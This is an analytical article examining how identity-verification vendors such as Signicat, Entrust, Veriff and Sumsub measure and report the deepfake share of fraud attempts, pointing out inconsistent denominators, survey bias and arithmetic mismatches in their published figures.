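# Vendor estimates of the deepfake share of identity-verification fraud attempts

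## How remote identity checks work and what the percentages measure

Identity verification checks remotely that a person is who they claim to be, usually by comparing a photo of an identity document with a selfie or short video. Banks, crypto exchanges, lenders and gambling sites buy the check from specialist vendors and run it mostly at onboarding, when a customer opens an account. The vendors also publish fraud figures, which in recent years have prominently featured deepfakes, meaning faces, videos or voices generated or altered with AI. In identity verification, deepfakes are mostly face swaps, fully synthetic faces and animated photographs.

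Two figures circulate more widely than the rest. Signicat's *The Battle Against AI-driven Identity Fraud* put deepfakes at 6.5% of fraud attempts. *Rise of Sophisticated Fraud and Deepfakes at Scale*, by Markey and Horswell (2024) of the security company Entrust, reported one deepfake attempt every five minutes. Converting between Signicat's share and Entrust's frequency would require knowing how many checks and fraud attempts the figures are based on.

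### One account opening, step by step

Suppose a woman opens an online bank account from her phone. The bank's app asks her to photograph her passport. Software reads her name, date of birth and document number from the picture, compares the printed text with the machine-readable lines at the foot of the page, and looks for signs of forgery. *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a 2025 paper on the EU's digital identity wallet by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, warns that poor lighting, focus or image distortion can spoil this reading. The agencies would rather have the phone read the document's chip, but some national laws restrict this. They add that many security features, such as raised print and ultraviolet marks, are meant to be inspected by hand and are of little use through a phone camera.

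The app then asks for a selfie or a short video. A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, sometimes by asking the user to turn their head, and a face match compares the user's face with the passport portrait. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require that the matching software pair two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. A good face match does not rule out a deepfake, because a deepfake of the passport holder is made to match the portrait.

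Meanwhile the app checks whether the picture comes from a real camera, whether the phone is real, and whether the same device has recently applied under other names. Some cases then go to a human reviewer. *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, distinguishes services that decide without a human from those where an operator reviews only low-scoring cases, those where an operator reviews every case, and those that use live video calls. So a "fraud attempt" in a vendor's statistics may have been identified by software alone or by a trained person, depending on the vendor.

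At the end of the check, the bank or its vendor approves the application, declines it or asks for another try. The vendor records any session it marks as fraudulent as a fraud attempt, but the standard of proof varies. Veriff's *Identity Fraud Report 2027* counts attempts "flagged as potentially fraudulent", while Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* counts requests that the company declined after fraud "was confirmed". A genuine customer whom a detector wrongly stops is counted too, unless a reviewer corrects the error.

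### Presentation, injection and the overlap with deepfakes

A fraudster can get a false face into this process in two ways. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a mask, a printed photograph or a screen, for example. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the live camera feed with other images or video, which still have to pass any liveness test the vendor runs. Liveness checks were first developed to stop presentation attacks, and David Birch and Steve Pannifer of the consultancy Consult Hyperion, writing in Signicat's report, thought a deepfake on a screen should be fairly easy to detect. They expected injection to be hard to detect and much easier to repeat at scale, because it needs no physical screen or camera. NIST considers every type of remote check vulnerable in some way, including live video calls.

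ENISA separates the instrument of an attack (the false or stolen face) from the method (how it reaches the software). A deepfake is an instrument, and a fraudster can either play it on a tablet in front of the camera (a presentation attack) or feed the file into the data stream (an injection attack). Injection attacks don't always use deepfakes, because a fraudster may instead inject a recording of a real person's earlier session, which ENISA notes is genuine, not synthetic. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, the company's report on the year to August 2026, states that "a significant share of injected traffic isn't synthetic at all".

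Some deepfakes are injected, so adding a vendor's deepfake count to its injection attack count includes those cases twice. Using injection attacks as a proxy for deepfakes would include stolen footage and miss the deepfakes that fraudsters held up on screens.

Other categories also overlap. The threat table in NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* illustrates injection with a deepfake video that impersonates the person on a stolen driver's licence. That session is an injection attack, a deepfake and identity theft, so vendors that allow only one label per session may classify it differently.

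The word "deepfake" can cover different kinds of fraud. Shufti divides the AI-enabled fraud it caught in the first half of 2026 into deepfake documents (80.10%), synthetic identities (12.31%), injected videos (4.01%) and face swaps (3.58%). Its "deepfake documents" include genuine documents with a substituted photograph or changed data fields, which many readers would call forgeries. If the term covered only faces and video, at most 7.6% of the same cases would qualify, and that figure includes injected videos that may be real recordings.

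### Three measures and their denominators

Vendors report deepfakes as attempts per unit of time, as a share of fraud attempts, or as a share of all checks. For example, a hypothetical vendor runs 1,000,000 checks in a year, flags 20,000 of them as fraud attempts, and classes 1,000 of those as deepfakes. The same 1,000 deepfakes make up 5% of fraud attempts (1,000 ÷ 20,000) and 0.1% of all checks (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000), and they occur about once every nine hours (8,760 hours in a year ÷ 1,000).

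The two percentages connect through the fraud rate, which is fraud attempts divided by all checks:

deepfakes ÷ all checks = (deepfakes ÷ fraud attempts) × (fraud attempts ÷ all checks)

For the invented vendor that is 5% × 2% = 0.1%.

Each measure can change while the risk to any one bank stays the same. Attempts per hour rise as a vendor grows. If the invented vendor doubled its customers and nothing else changed, it would receive a deepfake every four and a half hours. The deepfake share of fraud attempts rises when other fraud falls. If the invented vendor's other fraud fell from 19,000 attempts to 9,000 and the number of deepfakes stayed the same, its deepfake share would double to 10%. This may be affecting real figures, since Entrust reports that document fraud on its platform fell from 3.1% to 2.5% of checks in a year. The deepfake share of all checks is the steadiest of the three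 measures and the most useful to a bank that wants to know its exposure, though it still varies with the mix of industries and countries a vendor serves.

The denominator can also be narrower than it looks. Alongside the five-minute figure, Markey and Horswell put deepfakes at 40% of fraud attempts against video-based face checks. That percentage excludes forged documents and fraud against still selfies, so it is consistent with a much lower share of all fraud. Shufti's figures for the crypto industry are unusual in allowing conversion between measures. It classed 22.49% of crypto verification requests as identity fraud and 2.62% as AI and deepfake images. If both are shares of all requests, as they appear to be, deepfakes make up about 12% of crypto fraud.

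Fraud rates differ so much between vendors that their deepfake shares cannot safely be compared. For crypto, Entrust gives a fraud rate of 5.8% in the year to August 2026, roughly a quarter of Shufti's. The two companies have different customers and different rules for what counts. A vendor's figure for a given year can also change between reports. Veriff's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* put fraud at 4.18% of verification attempts in 2025, but the next edition gives 3.8% for the same year.

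### One fraudster, many attempts

All of these figures count sessions, so a person who fails and tries again is counted each time. *Fraudsters Are Relentless, But They Keep Failing* (Sorensen, 2022), a blog post for the vendor AuthenticID, describes a man who repeatedly tried to use one woman's stolen driving licence between 7:14 and 8:19 one evening. He switched devices and moved from her real licence to a fake one with another face, then to a fake passport, then back, so one man with one victim produced six fraud attempts of several kinds.

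Veriff has the best data on how common repeat attempts are. Another attempt followed 55% of its fraud declines within 90 days. About half of those attempts were at the same business, and 62% of that group came within an hour. The report's opening page applies the 62% to all declined IDs, but the detailed figures imply about 17% of fraud declines. Veriff also found that, among identities that had passed at least one check before a fraud decline, the most frequently used 1% each appeared in at least 38 attempts across at least a dozen businesses.

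Suppose one of the invented vendor's deepfake users retries fifty times and the vendor catches every retry. The vendor then has 1,050 deepfakes among 20,050 fraud attempts in 1,000,050 checks, and all three measures go up although the number of fraudsters has not changed. One person's retries have little effect at this scale, but an organised campaign can have a much larger one. AU10TIX's *Global Identity Fraud Report* (2024) describes an eight-month attack in 2023 in which more than 22,000 would-be customers presented AI-generated variations of a single US passport template. Biometric Update's *Generative AI enabling identity fraud at scale* gives the count as 22,080, half of them within two to three weeks. The table adds a campaign of that size to the invented vendor's year, classed first as deepfakes and then as ordinary document fraud.

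| | Time between deepfakes | Share of fraud attempts | Share of all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vendor | 8 h 46 min | 5.0% | 0.100% |
| With fifty retries by one person | 8 h 21 min | 5.2% | 0.105% |
| With 22,080 attempts, classed as deepfakes | 23 min | 54.8% | 2.26% |
| With 22,080 attempts, classed as document fraud | 8 h 46 min | 2.4% | 0.098% |

One criminal operation can thus lift the deepfake share from 5% to 55% or halve it, depending on a decision about labels.

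Retries distort the deepfake share of fraud only when deepfake users retry more or less often than other fraudsters. If twenty people made all 1,000 of the deepfake attempts, at fifty each, and 19,000 different people made the other 19,000 attempts, deepfake users would be 0.1% of the fraudsters but account for 5% of the attempts. If the other fraudsters also tried fifty times each, there would be 380 of them, and the deepfake share would be 5% by either count. Veriff's retry data cover all kinds of fraud declines, so we can't use them to tell which case is closer to the truth. In both cases, counting people instead of attempts lowers the frequency from one deepfake attempt every nine hours to one new deepfake user every eighteen days.

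Vendors have some ways to count the people behind fraud attempts. Entrust's Known Faces product recognises repeat applicants at onboarding. Shufti links sessions through shared documents, devices and internet addresses. Its largest cluster tied 70 identities to 13 devices, with one device behind 16 requests. Such links are imperfect, because a fraudster can change the face each time and members of a household may legitimately share a phone. Vendors could still use them to publish a rough count of fraud operations beside the number of attempts.

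### Who publishes the figures, and what other evidence exists

The companies that publish these estimates also sell defences against the fraud they count. Signicat's report ends with several pages on the company's products, including VideoID, the video check that supplied some of the report's data. Entrust advises readers to add device intelligence, which it lists among its own capabilities. This commercial interest gives vendors a reason to choose the most alarming of three correct measures, and to report growth rates rather than levels. It is a weaker reason to doubt the underlying counts, because the same companies also publish findings that do little to help their sales. Entrust's document fraud rate is the lowest in the eight years of its report, and Veriff called AI-powered fraud "a small fraction of the total" in 2025.

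Vendors' platform records contain large amounts of data from real identity checks, but they cover only the vendor's own customers. Entrust draws on millions of verifications a year across 195 countries. Sumsub analysed more than four million fraud attempts for its 2025–2026 report, using data only from customers who consented and countries where its platform is heavily used. The report also uses a survey of more than 1,200 end-users. Surveys like this one, or Signicat's survey of fraud managers, record what people believe or remember, and press accounts can easily mix up survey figures with those from platform records.

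Detector tests, a third kind of evidence, measure how often software catches known fakes and how often it stops genuine people, but not how many fakes are in circulation. Official records and case reports come from outside the industry, though some rely on vendor data. ENISA's statement that injection attacks were about five times as frequent as presentation attacks in 2022, for example, rests on data from the vendor iProov. Case reports can also show what the fraudster gained, which platform records usually don't. In a UK Gambling Commission case that Shufti cites, fraudsters used more than 5,900 scans of identity and financial documents to make nearly £80,000 through gambling accounts.

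## Signicat's platform records and its survey of fraud managers

Signicat, a Norwegian identity company, published *The Battle Against AI-driven Identity Fraud* with Consult Hyperion in May 2024. Two of its best-known figures, the 6.5% deepfake share and the 2,137% rise, come from Signicat's own platform records. A third, that 42.5% of fraud attempts use AI, is the average guess of 1,206 fraud managers in a survey.

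### The arithmetic of the 2,137% rise

According to Signicat, deepfakes rose from 0.1% of fraud attempts in 2021 to "around 6.5%" in 2024. The company doesn't give a sample size or explain how it recognised a deepfake, or which of its products and countries the records cover. The detection method affects the trend as well as the level. Signicat's VideoID check tests for injected video and deepfakes, and if the company added or improved those tests between 2021 and 2024, part of the rise consists of fakes that it would previously have missed.

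The three published numbers are also inconsistent. A rise from 0.1% to 6.5% is an increase of 6,400%, not 2,137%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even a rise from just under 0.15% to 6.45% would be about 4,200%. If the share did rise by 2,137% to 6.5%, it started at about 0.29% (6.5 ÷ 22.37). Signicat may instead have meant that the number of deepfake attempts rose by 2,137%. It reports that all fraud attempts rose by 80% over the same three years, so the deepfake share would have risen 12.4-fold (22.37 ÷ 1.8), from about 0.52%.

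| Reading | Starting share | Final share | Rise in share | Rise in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both published shares are right | 0.1% | 6.5% | 6,400% | 11,600% |
| 2,137% is the rise in share, and 6.5% is right | 0.29% | 6.5% | 2,137% | about 3,900% |
| 2,137% is the rise in number, and 6.5% is right | 0.52% | 6.5% | about 1,140% | 2,137% |
| 2,137% is the rise in share, and 0.1% is right | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2,137% | about 3,900% |

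The cause of the mismatch is unknown. Signicat may have compared different periods or products, switched denominators between figures, or made a mistake. A press release the company issued nine months later doesn't explain it. In the version reprinted by Treasury Today as *Fraud attempts with deepfakes have increased by 2137%* (2025), Signicat's chief product and marketing officer, Pinar Alpay, cites the 0.1% and the 6.5% and incorrectly adds that "this represents an increase of 2137%".

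Growth rates this high also depend heavily on the starting count. For example, an increase from 19 deepfakes to 425 is 2,137%, but an increase from 25 to 425 is only 1,600%. Signicat's real counts may be much larger, but nobody outside the company can tell. The 6.5% figure is more useful because it doesn't depend on how many deepfakes the company caught in 2021. The share rises at least twelvefold under all four readings, and the published numbers don't support a more exact estimate.

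### Injection and presentation attacks in VideoID

Signicat also charts injection and presentation attacks as percentages of all fraud cases in its VideoID data. The chart has two series of four values each. Signicat describes injection attacks as increasing and presentation attacks as "plateauing". Only the higher series levels off, so it apparently represents presentation attacks and the lower one injection attacks.

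| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection attacks | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Presentation attacks | 7.6% | 8.6% | 12.6% | 12% |
| Total | 9.1% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 19.5% |

On this reading, presentation attacks were still more common than injection attacks in 2024, and about four fifths of VideoID fraud involved neither. The last column covers at most five months of 2024, because the report came out in May of that year. The injection share more than doubled between 2023 and those months, but a single organised campaign could have caused much of the increase.

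Signicat concludes from the chart that deepfakes have become more common and more sophisticated, but the chart can't establish that because neither kind of attack always involves a deepfake. The injection share rose by 6 percentage points while the deepfake share rose by 6.4, as one would expect if fraudsters injected most of the new deepfakes. But the 6.5% deepfake share may have a different denominator from the chart, and the figures would fit equally well if many fraudsters had switched from wearing masks to holding up deepfakes on screens.

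### What the 42.5% averages

The research firm Censuswide ran the survey online for Signicat between 22 March and 23 April 2024. The respondents worked at banks, insurers, payment providers and fintechs in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the UK, and all had a say in decisions about fraud. They estimated what share of the fraud attempts their organisations detected used AI. The average answer was 42.5%, and one in nine respondents put the figure as high as 70%.

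Signicat's definition of AI-driven identity fraud is much broader than deepfakes. It includes forged documents, phishing and social engineering, so a manager could reasonably count a phishing email written with a chatbot. The 42.5% and the 6.5% could therefore both be right, but neither is evidence for the other.

It's unclear how the managers could have known the answer. A manager can seldom tell what software produced a forged payslip or a fluent phishing email. In their foreword, Birch and Pannifer write that practitioners have to "rely on anecdotal evidence" about current fraud, because reported data cover past fraud. The respondents' knowledge of the subject was also patchy. Signicat listed six AI-driven techniques and asked which ones they had heard of. The best known were deepfake impersonation and the use of AI to forge identities, at 32% each, and 27% had heard of credential stuffing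 (trying stolen passwords on many sites). If two thirds of the managers really hadn't heard of deepfake impersonation, few were in a position to estimate how much of their fraud used AI.

About 78% of respondents agreed that deepfakes are a common way to commit identity fraud, and 75% agreed that deepfakes will never be convincing enough to fool financial institutions, so at least 53% agreed with both statements. A person can hold both views if they think that fraudsters often try deepfakes and always fail. But agreement was between 73% and 78% for nearly every statement in the survey. For example, 76% said that a lack of budget hindered them, and 77% said that they were increasing their budget. This suggests that many respondents agreed with whatever statements Censuswide gave them, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

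The average gives every respondent the same weight, so it would not equal the share of fraud attempts that use AI even if every answer were accurate. Suppose a large bank detects 100,000 attempts, 10% of them using AI, and a small insurer detects 100, 75% of them using AI. Their managers' answers average 42.5%, but only about 10% of the two firms' combined attempts use AI. Signicat doesn't mention weighting the answers by size.

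Signicat gives two incompatible definitions of 29%, a second figure from the same part of the survey. In the text, 29% is the success rate of AI-driven attempts, the same as for fraud in general, and Signicat concludes that AI fraud is as effective as the traditional kind. In the chart beside it, 29% is the share of successful attempts that use AI. If AI attempts succeeded as often as others, that share would be 42.5%, the same as their share of all attempts. A share of 29% would mean they succeed a little over half as often as others ((29 ÷ 42.5) ÷ (71 ÷ 57.5) = 0.55). Depending on which version is right, respondents thought either that AI made no difference to a fraudster's chances or that attempts using it were less likely to succeed.

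### Why surveys overstate cybercrime

Surveys of cybercrime had a poor reputation long before deepfakes. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined estimates of financial losses and found that a handful of unverified answers often supplied most of the total. In a 2006 US government survey of identity theft, two answers out of about 5,000 would have tripled the estimate if the analysts had not discarded them. Errors tend to push the total up because reported losses can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Florêncio and Herley compare this with surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female sexual partners as women report male ones, which is impossible if the two groups are equal in size. Most of the excess comes from a few men who give very high answers.

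The part of this criticism about outliers doesn't apply to the 42.5% average. A percentage can't exceed 100, so one extreme answer among 1,206 moves the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the one in nine respondents who gave high estimates all answered 70%, everyone else still averaged about 39%.

The upward bias can remain without them, though, when the true figure is low. If AI featured in 5% of attempts, a manager could guess at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. Suppose that 60% of the managers knew the right answer and the others picked numbers at random between 0 and 100. The average would be 23%, more than four times the true figure. Florêncio and Herley make the related point that when a survey measures something rarer than careless or dishonest answers, no increase in sample size can fix the estimate. They also complain that most cybercrime surveys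 publish only a mean or a total. Signicat likewise gives the 42.5% without a median, which would help show whether most managers gave similar answers or were widely split.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" could be placed in such surveys. A colleague quoted that verdict in Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). He had also written that security surveys were too flawed to serve as evidence, but he wanted to make a small exception. Signicat's survey probably deserves a similar exception for questions that managers can answer from their own knowledge, such as whether they have a dedicated team (78% did) or have started putting in place measures against AI-driven identity fraud (22% had).

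### How press releases merged the two sources

In the full report, Signicat calls the 42.5% figure "estimated". FinTech Global's *Signicat report reveals growing threat of AI-driven identity fraud* (2024), published on 31 May, lists it among the key findings without saying that respondents had estimated it. Signicat's own download page for *Battle Against AI-driven Identity Fraud* also omits the qualifier, giving the finding as "42.5% of detected fraud involves AI".

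Signicat announced the same results again on 8 October 2024 in a press release, *42.5% of fraud attempts are now AI-driven* (2024), and described the spring survey as "new data". An earlier release had the vaguer headline "Over a third of fraud attempts targeting financial institutions now use AI". In the October release, Signicat also stated that fraud attempts in the financial sector had risen 80% over three years, but this figure comes from its platform records and covers only its own customers.

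The release of 20 February 2025, which Treasury Today reprinted, led with the 2,137% figure and made further changes. Fraud attempts that "use AI" became attempts "due to AI". The release also reported that 22% of organisations had implemented "AI-based fraud prevention tools", although the figure was for those that had started on measures against AI-driven fraud. Alpay is quoted describing the 0.1% and 6.5% as shares of attempts "we detected", so a careful reader could tell that they came from the platform. But the release gives only the methodology of the Censuswide survey, and the 6.5% presented as the figure for "today" was by then at least nine months old.

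Journalists working from that text made understandable mistakes. Quinn's *Deepfake Fraud Explodes 2,000% In Three Years*, in the Scottish technology site Digit, called the results "fresh research" and attributed the one-in-15 figure to the survey of 1,200 managers. Insurance Times dated the report itself to 21 February 2025 and referred to deepfake fraud "incidents", which suggests completed frauds, although Signicat had counted attempts. Readers who trust these accounts would think that more than a thousand institutions had independently reported the 6.5% figure, which comes from one vendor's records.

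### The 2025 survey and the missing update

Signicat commissioned another survey the following year, this time with the consultancy Red Goat Cyber Security. The research company Sapio questioned more than 900 fraud decision-makers in nine European countries in March and April 2025, and the sample now included gambling and car companies, according to Biometric Update's *Businesses fight identity fraud surge with misplaced confidence, lack of insight*. Signicat's *The Battle in the Dark* (2025) gives the results, and its headline finding is that 19% of transactions and customer onboardings are fraudulent.

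That number is another estimate, and it's hard to believe. Veriff flagged 3.8% of the identity checks it ran in 2025, a fifth of the rate that Signicat's respondents gave, and everyday transactions by existing customers should be safer than new applications. The likely explanation is in the release, published as FF News' *Fighting Blind* (2025), which reports that 47% of the businesses surveyed did not track fraud consistently and 55% did not measure its impact. In a webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Sophisticated, industrialized fraud demands proactive identity defense*, Alpay said such businesses relied on perception over data. She was criticising their defences, but the criticism applies equally to the answers they gave her company. Respondents also put the cost of identity fraud and its prevention at 22% of annual revenue, with gambling the highest at 28.6% in Signicat's breakdown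 by sector.

In the 2025 survey, 71% of respondents agreed that fraudsters use AI in most of the fraud against them. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 42.5%, which is an average of managers' estimates rather than the share who agreed with a statement. An FF News headline confused similar measures when it turned the 59% of businesses that reported a rise in identity fraud into a "59% Surge in Attacks".

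Signicat's platform records do not support the surge that most survey respondents perceived. In 2024, the company reported that over three years identity fraud attempts had risen 74% and all fraud attempts 80%. In 2025, according to Biometric Update, it reported rises of 69% and 88% over four years. If both reports count from the same year and in the same way, identity fraud attempts fell by about 3% in the latest year and all fraud attempts rose by about 4%. This comparison rests on four rounded percentages, and Signicat's customers may not resemble the companies in the survey.

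The 2025 platform figures include a share for "ID fraud", which Biometric Update puts at 9.3% of all attempts in a passage about forged documents. They apparently don't include a new deepfake share, since there is none in Signicat's list of key findings or in a second account of the report, Biometric Update's *Signicat digs into identity fraud risks in remote onboarding, account recovery*. *Kyckr, Signicat data show limits of one-time identity checks* (McConvey, 2026) covers more recent Signicat research, on the movement of UK fraud from onboarding towards logins and transactions. The 6.5% from spring 2024 therefore appears to be the only deepfake share that Signicat has published for the years since 2021.

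## Entrust's yearly counts and the figures of other vendors

Entrust's deepfake figures come from a series of identity fraud reports that it took over when it bought Onfido, an identity verification company, in April 2024. Onfido published a report every November, and Entrust has continued the series. Each edition is named after the coming year but uses data from the twelve months to August or September. Below, each year refers to the reporting period that ended in it, so "2024" means the twelve months to August 2024.

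The headline measure changes from one edition to the next. Onfido (2023) led with a growth rate, Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* (2024) with a frequency, and Entrust's *2026 Identity Fraud Report* with a share. Entrust's *2027 Identity Fraud Report: The Professionalization of Fraud* returned to a frequency and added a growth rate.

| Published | Period of the data | Claim | Measured against |
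|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sept 2022 – Sept 2023 | Deepfakes up 31-fold | Previous year (number or share not stated) |
| November 2024 | Sept 2023 – Aug 2024 | One every five minutes | Time |
| | | 5% | Fraud attempts against selfie checks |
| | | 24% | Fraud attempts against motion checks |
| | | 40% | Fraud attempts against video checks |
| November 2025 | Sept 2024 – Sept 2025 | One in five | All biometric fraud attempts |
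| | | Deepfaked selfies up 58% | Previous year (apparently their share of selfie fraud) |
| November 2026 | Sept 2025 – Aug 2026 | One every three minutes | Time |
| | | Detections up 165% | Previous year's number |

A selfie check needs only a still photo, while a motion check is a liveness check that requires the user to move. Biometric fraud is fraud against any face check, as opposed to document fraud.

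### The 31-fold rise and the Fraud Lab

Onfido gave no counts for its 31-fold rise. A chart in the 2026 edition puts deepfakes at 0%, 5% and 8% of selfie fraud in three successive years. The 5% matches the 2024 figure in Infosecurity Magazine's *One Deepfake Digital Identity Attack Strikes Every Five Minutes*, so the 0% must belong to 2023. The 31-fold rise therefore ended at less than 0.5% of selfie fraud. The share among motion checks in 2023 was probably 2%. Entrust's *Identity Fraud Report 2024* page gives the increase as 3,000%, which is equivalent to a 31-fold rise.

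Onfido announced the rise together with its new Fraud Lab, which creates synthetic attacks to train detectors. The lab's head, Vincent Guillevic, said that a model needs about 3,000 fraud samples, but that Onfido's specialists often had only one or two real ones to copy. The company said the lab had improved its detection rate for biometric fraud ninefold in six months. Taken literally, this means Onfido had previously caught at most a ninth of such fraud. The improvement would then have multiplied the count by nine even if fraudsters changed nothing, leaving only a 3.4-fold rise to explain. But Onfido may have meant that a ninth as many fakes now got through, in which case the effect on the count could be small.

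### The apparent fall in 2025

One deepfake every five minutes comes to about 105,000 a year, and one every three minutes to about 175,000. If 175,000 is 165% more than the year before, then Entrust detected about 66,000 deepfakes in 2025 (175,000 ÷ 2.65), or one every eight minutes. That would be 37% fewer than in 2024. Rounding can't explain the drop, because the number would still have fallen by 17% if "five minutes" was really 5.5 and "three minutes" was really 2.5.

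Entrust described 2025 quite differently at the time. Its press release was headed "Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise" and said that "instances of deepfaked selfies increased by 58%". But the chart shows deepfakes rising from 5% to 8% of selfie fraud. That is a 60% increase based on rounded figures, so the 58% probably refers to their share rather than their number. The number of deepfaked selfies could have grown more slowly or even fallen. Entrust had similarly announced a "244% surge" in digital document forgeries the year before, when their share of document fraud rose by 244%, from 16.7% to 57.5%.

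The overall deepfake share may have halved in 2025. Markey and Horswell applied the 40% for 2024 to video checks only, but Crowdfund Insider's *Entrust, Onfido Report Map 2025 Fraud Trends* quotes the phrase "40% of all biometric fraud" from that year's report. If the quotation is accurate and Entrust measured both years in the same way, the share fell from two in five to the "one in five" that Entrust announced in 2025. But 40% is higher than both the 5% for selfies and the 24% for motion checks, so it must include a third kind of check with a much higher share, or cover only that kind.

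Entrust documents no cause for the apparent fall, but there are several candidates:

- **Normalisation.** In the first three editions, Entrust and Onfido normalised the data "by client and industry distribution", presumably so that a few large customers wouldn't dominate the results. The methodology note in the 2027 edition doesn't mention this. A weighted figure for 2024 and a raw count for 2026 would not be on the same scale.
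- **Estimation.** Markey and Horswell call the five-minute figure an estimate, without explaining how Entrust arrived at it.
- **Definitions.** The 2026 edition treats all biometric fraud other than deepfakes as presentation attacks, although a deepfake played on a screen is both. Videos of a screen were the largest category of motion-check fraud in all three years of the chart, at 52% to 63%, so moving some of them between categories would change the deepfake count considerably.
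- **Detection.** Entrust's software may have missed more deepfakes in 2025 as they became more realistic, then caught up in 2026.

The number of deepfakes aimed at Entrust's customers may also have actually fallen. Whatever the cause, the two frequencies imply growth of about 67% over two years, much less than the 165% Entrust reports for the second year alone.

### Where the 165% came from

Part of the growth in 2026 probably reflects growth in Entrust's business. The company reports that the number of injection attacks rose 224% while their rate rose 40%, which implies that the number of checks rose about 2.3-fold (3.24 ÷ 1.40). If the deepfake count comes from the same checks, deepfakes per check rose only about 15% (2.65 ÷ 2.31). But the injection figures may cover only customers who use a particular detection product, in which case the calculation wouldn't apply to deepfakes.

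Nearly all of the increase also seems to come from one industry. Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud* reports that digital-first banks received 22% of the deepfakes Entrust counted in 2025, and Entrust reports that attacks on them then rose 714%. With 66,000 deepfakes in 2025, that means a rise from about 14,500 to 118,000 at digital-first banks. Everywhere else the number rose from about 51,500 to 57,000, or roughly 10%. An organised campaign against a few large banks or a new customer that attracts many deepfakes could produce this pattern. Some crypto exchanges and lenders may have seen almost no change, despite the overall rise of 165%.

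The regional figures are harder to reconcile. Entrust reports growth of 462% in Europe, 2,200% in the Americas and 116% in Asia Pacific. For overall growth to be 165%, Asia Pacific would need at least 70% of all deepfakes in 2026, yet Entrust says Europe had the largest share. These figures can all be right only if many deepfakes in 2025 came from outside the three regions. The previous edition grouped the Middle East and Africa with Europe, so a change in regional boundaries may explain the discrepancy.

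### From a quarter of fraud to one check in 4,000

Deepfakes made up between a fifth and just over a quarter of motion-check fraud in both 2024 and 2025. Entrust puts the fraud rate for its motion check, Motion Liveness, at less than 0.1%. At most about a quarter of that 0.1%, or one motion check in 4,000, therefore involved a deepfake.

This calculation assumes that the 0.1% covers all flagged attempts. Entrust cites the figure as proof that the product is "highly effective at preventing fraud", so 0.1% could instead be the fraud that gets through. A chart in the same edition shows suspected injection attacks at around 0.3% for most of 2025. If the 0.1% covers all attempts, most injections must have targeted other kinds of check, such as document photos and selfies.

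Entrust finds that people attacking selfie checks mostly use low-tech methods, such as photographing a screen or a printout, while those attacking motion checks use deepfakes more. Motion checks therefore have the highest deepfake share despite their very low fraud rate. If a bank replaced selfie checks with motion checks and deterred most of the cruder fraudsters, the deepfake share of its fraud would rise even though the bank had become safer.

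### A trend that reversed

Entrust's document fraud figures show the risk of reading too much into one year. In 2024, Entrust announced that digital forgeries had overtaken physical counterfeits for the first time. Markey and Horswell explained that generative AI had made forgeries cheaper and easier to produce, but digital forgeries kept their lead for only one year.

| Share of document fraud | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
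|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital forgeries | 13.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 34.8% | 28.4% |
| Physical counterfeits | 72.7% | 73.2% | 32.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |

AI image tools improved over the same two years that the share of digital forgeries halved, so the tools' availability can't fully explain the 2024 peak. In its November 2025 release, Entrust described the 35% for 2025 as "up from a 29% average between 2022 and 2024". The average is correct, but the comparison leaves out the fall of 23 percentage points from 2024.

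Other parts of the series change just as abruptly. Onfido graded 80.3% of attacks as "easy" in 2023. Entrust graded 97.8% of document fraud as easy in 2025 but only 59.8% in 2026, while the share graded "medium" rose from about 2% to 39%. Entrust (2026) presented this as a 20-fold surge in sophisticated document fraud, but a new grading system seems at least as likely an explanation as a sudden improvement in criminals' skills. The fraud rate at traditional banks fell from 5.3% in 2024 to 1.5% in 2025. Entrust attributes the rate's long decline to the banks' investment in fraud prevention, but a change in which banks are its customers could have the same effect.

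Entrust's account of its overall fraud rate has also changed. The 2026 edition gives an average of 3.1% and describes it as "up from previous years". The 2027 edition gives 3.1% as the previous year's rate of document fraud, midway through a two-year fall of 44% from about 4.5%. The 2026 edition's figure may cover more than documents, but the two editions give opposite impressions of the trend.

### Deepfake shares at other vendors

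Sumsub's figure is the closest to Signicat's 6.5%. In *Democratization of fraud*, Sumsub reports that deepfakes made up 7% of all fraud attempts in 2024, after their number rose fourfold in a year. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Sumsub's total includes chargebacks (15%) and account takeovers (12%), which need not involve an identity check. Without them, the deepfake share would be 9.6%. Sumsub (2025) puts its overall fraud rate for 2024 at 2.6% of checks. If that rate covers the same kinds of fraud as the 7%, about one check in 550 involved a deepfake.

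Sumsub's 11% figure for 2025 covers only first-party fraud, in which the person being verified is the fraudster. Sumsub lists identity theft and account takeover separately as third-party fraud. If all deepfakes fell under first-party fraud, and first-party fraud made up 64% of all attempts, that 11% would equal 7% of the total. Sumsub's release doesn't give first-party fraud's share of all attempts, so the two percentages aren't enough to tell whether the overall deepfake share went up.

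Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation* (2025) based its headline on a different figure, a 180% rise in "sophisticated" fraud. This is Sumsub's term for attacks that combine several techniques, which may or may not include deepfakes. The 180% is again a rise in share, from 10% to 28% of identity fraud. Sumsub's fraud rate fell from 2.6% to 2.2% in the same year, so sophisticated fraud rose by about 137% as a proportion of checks.

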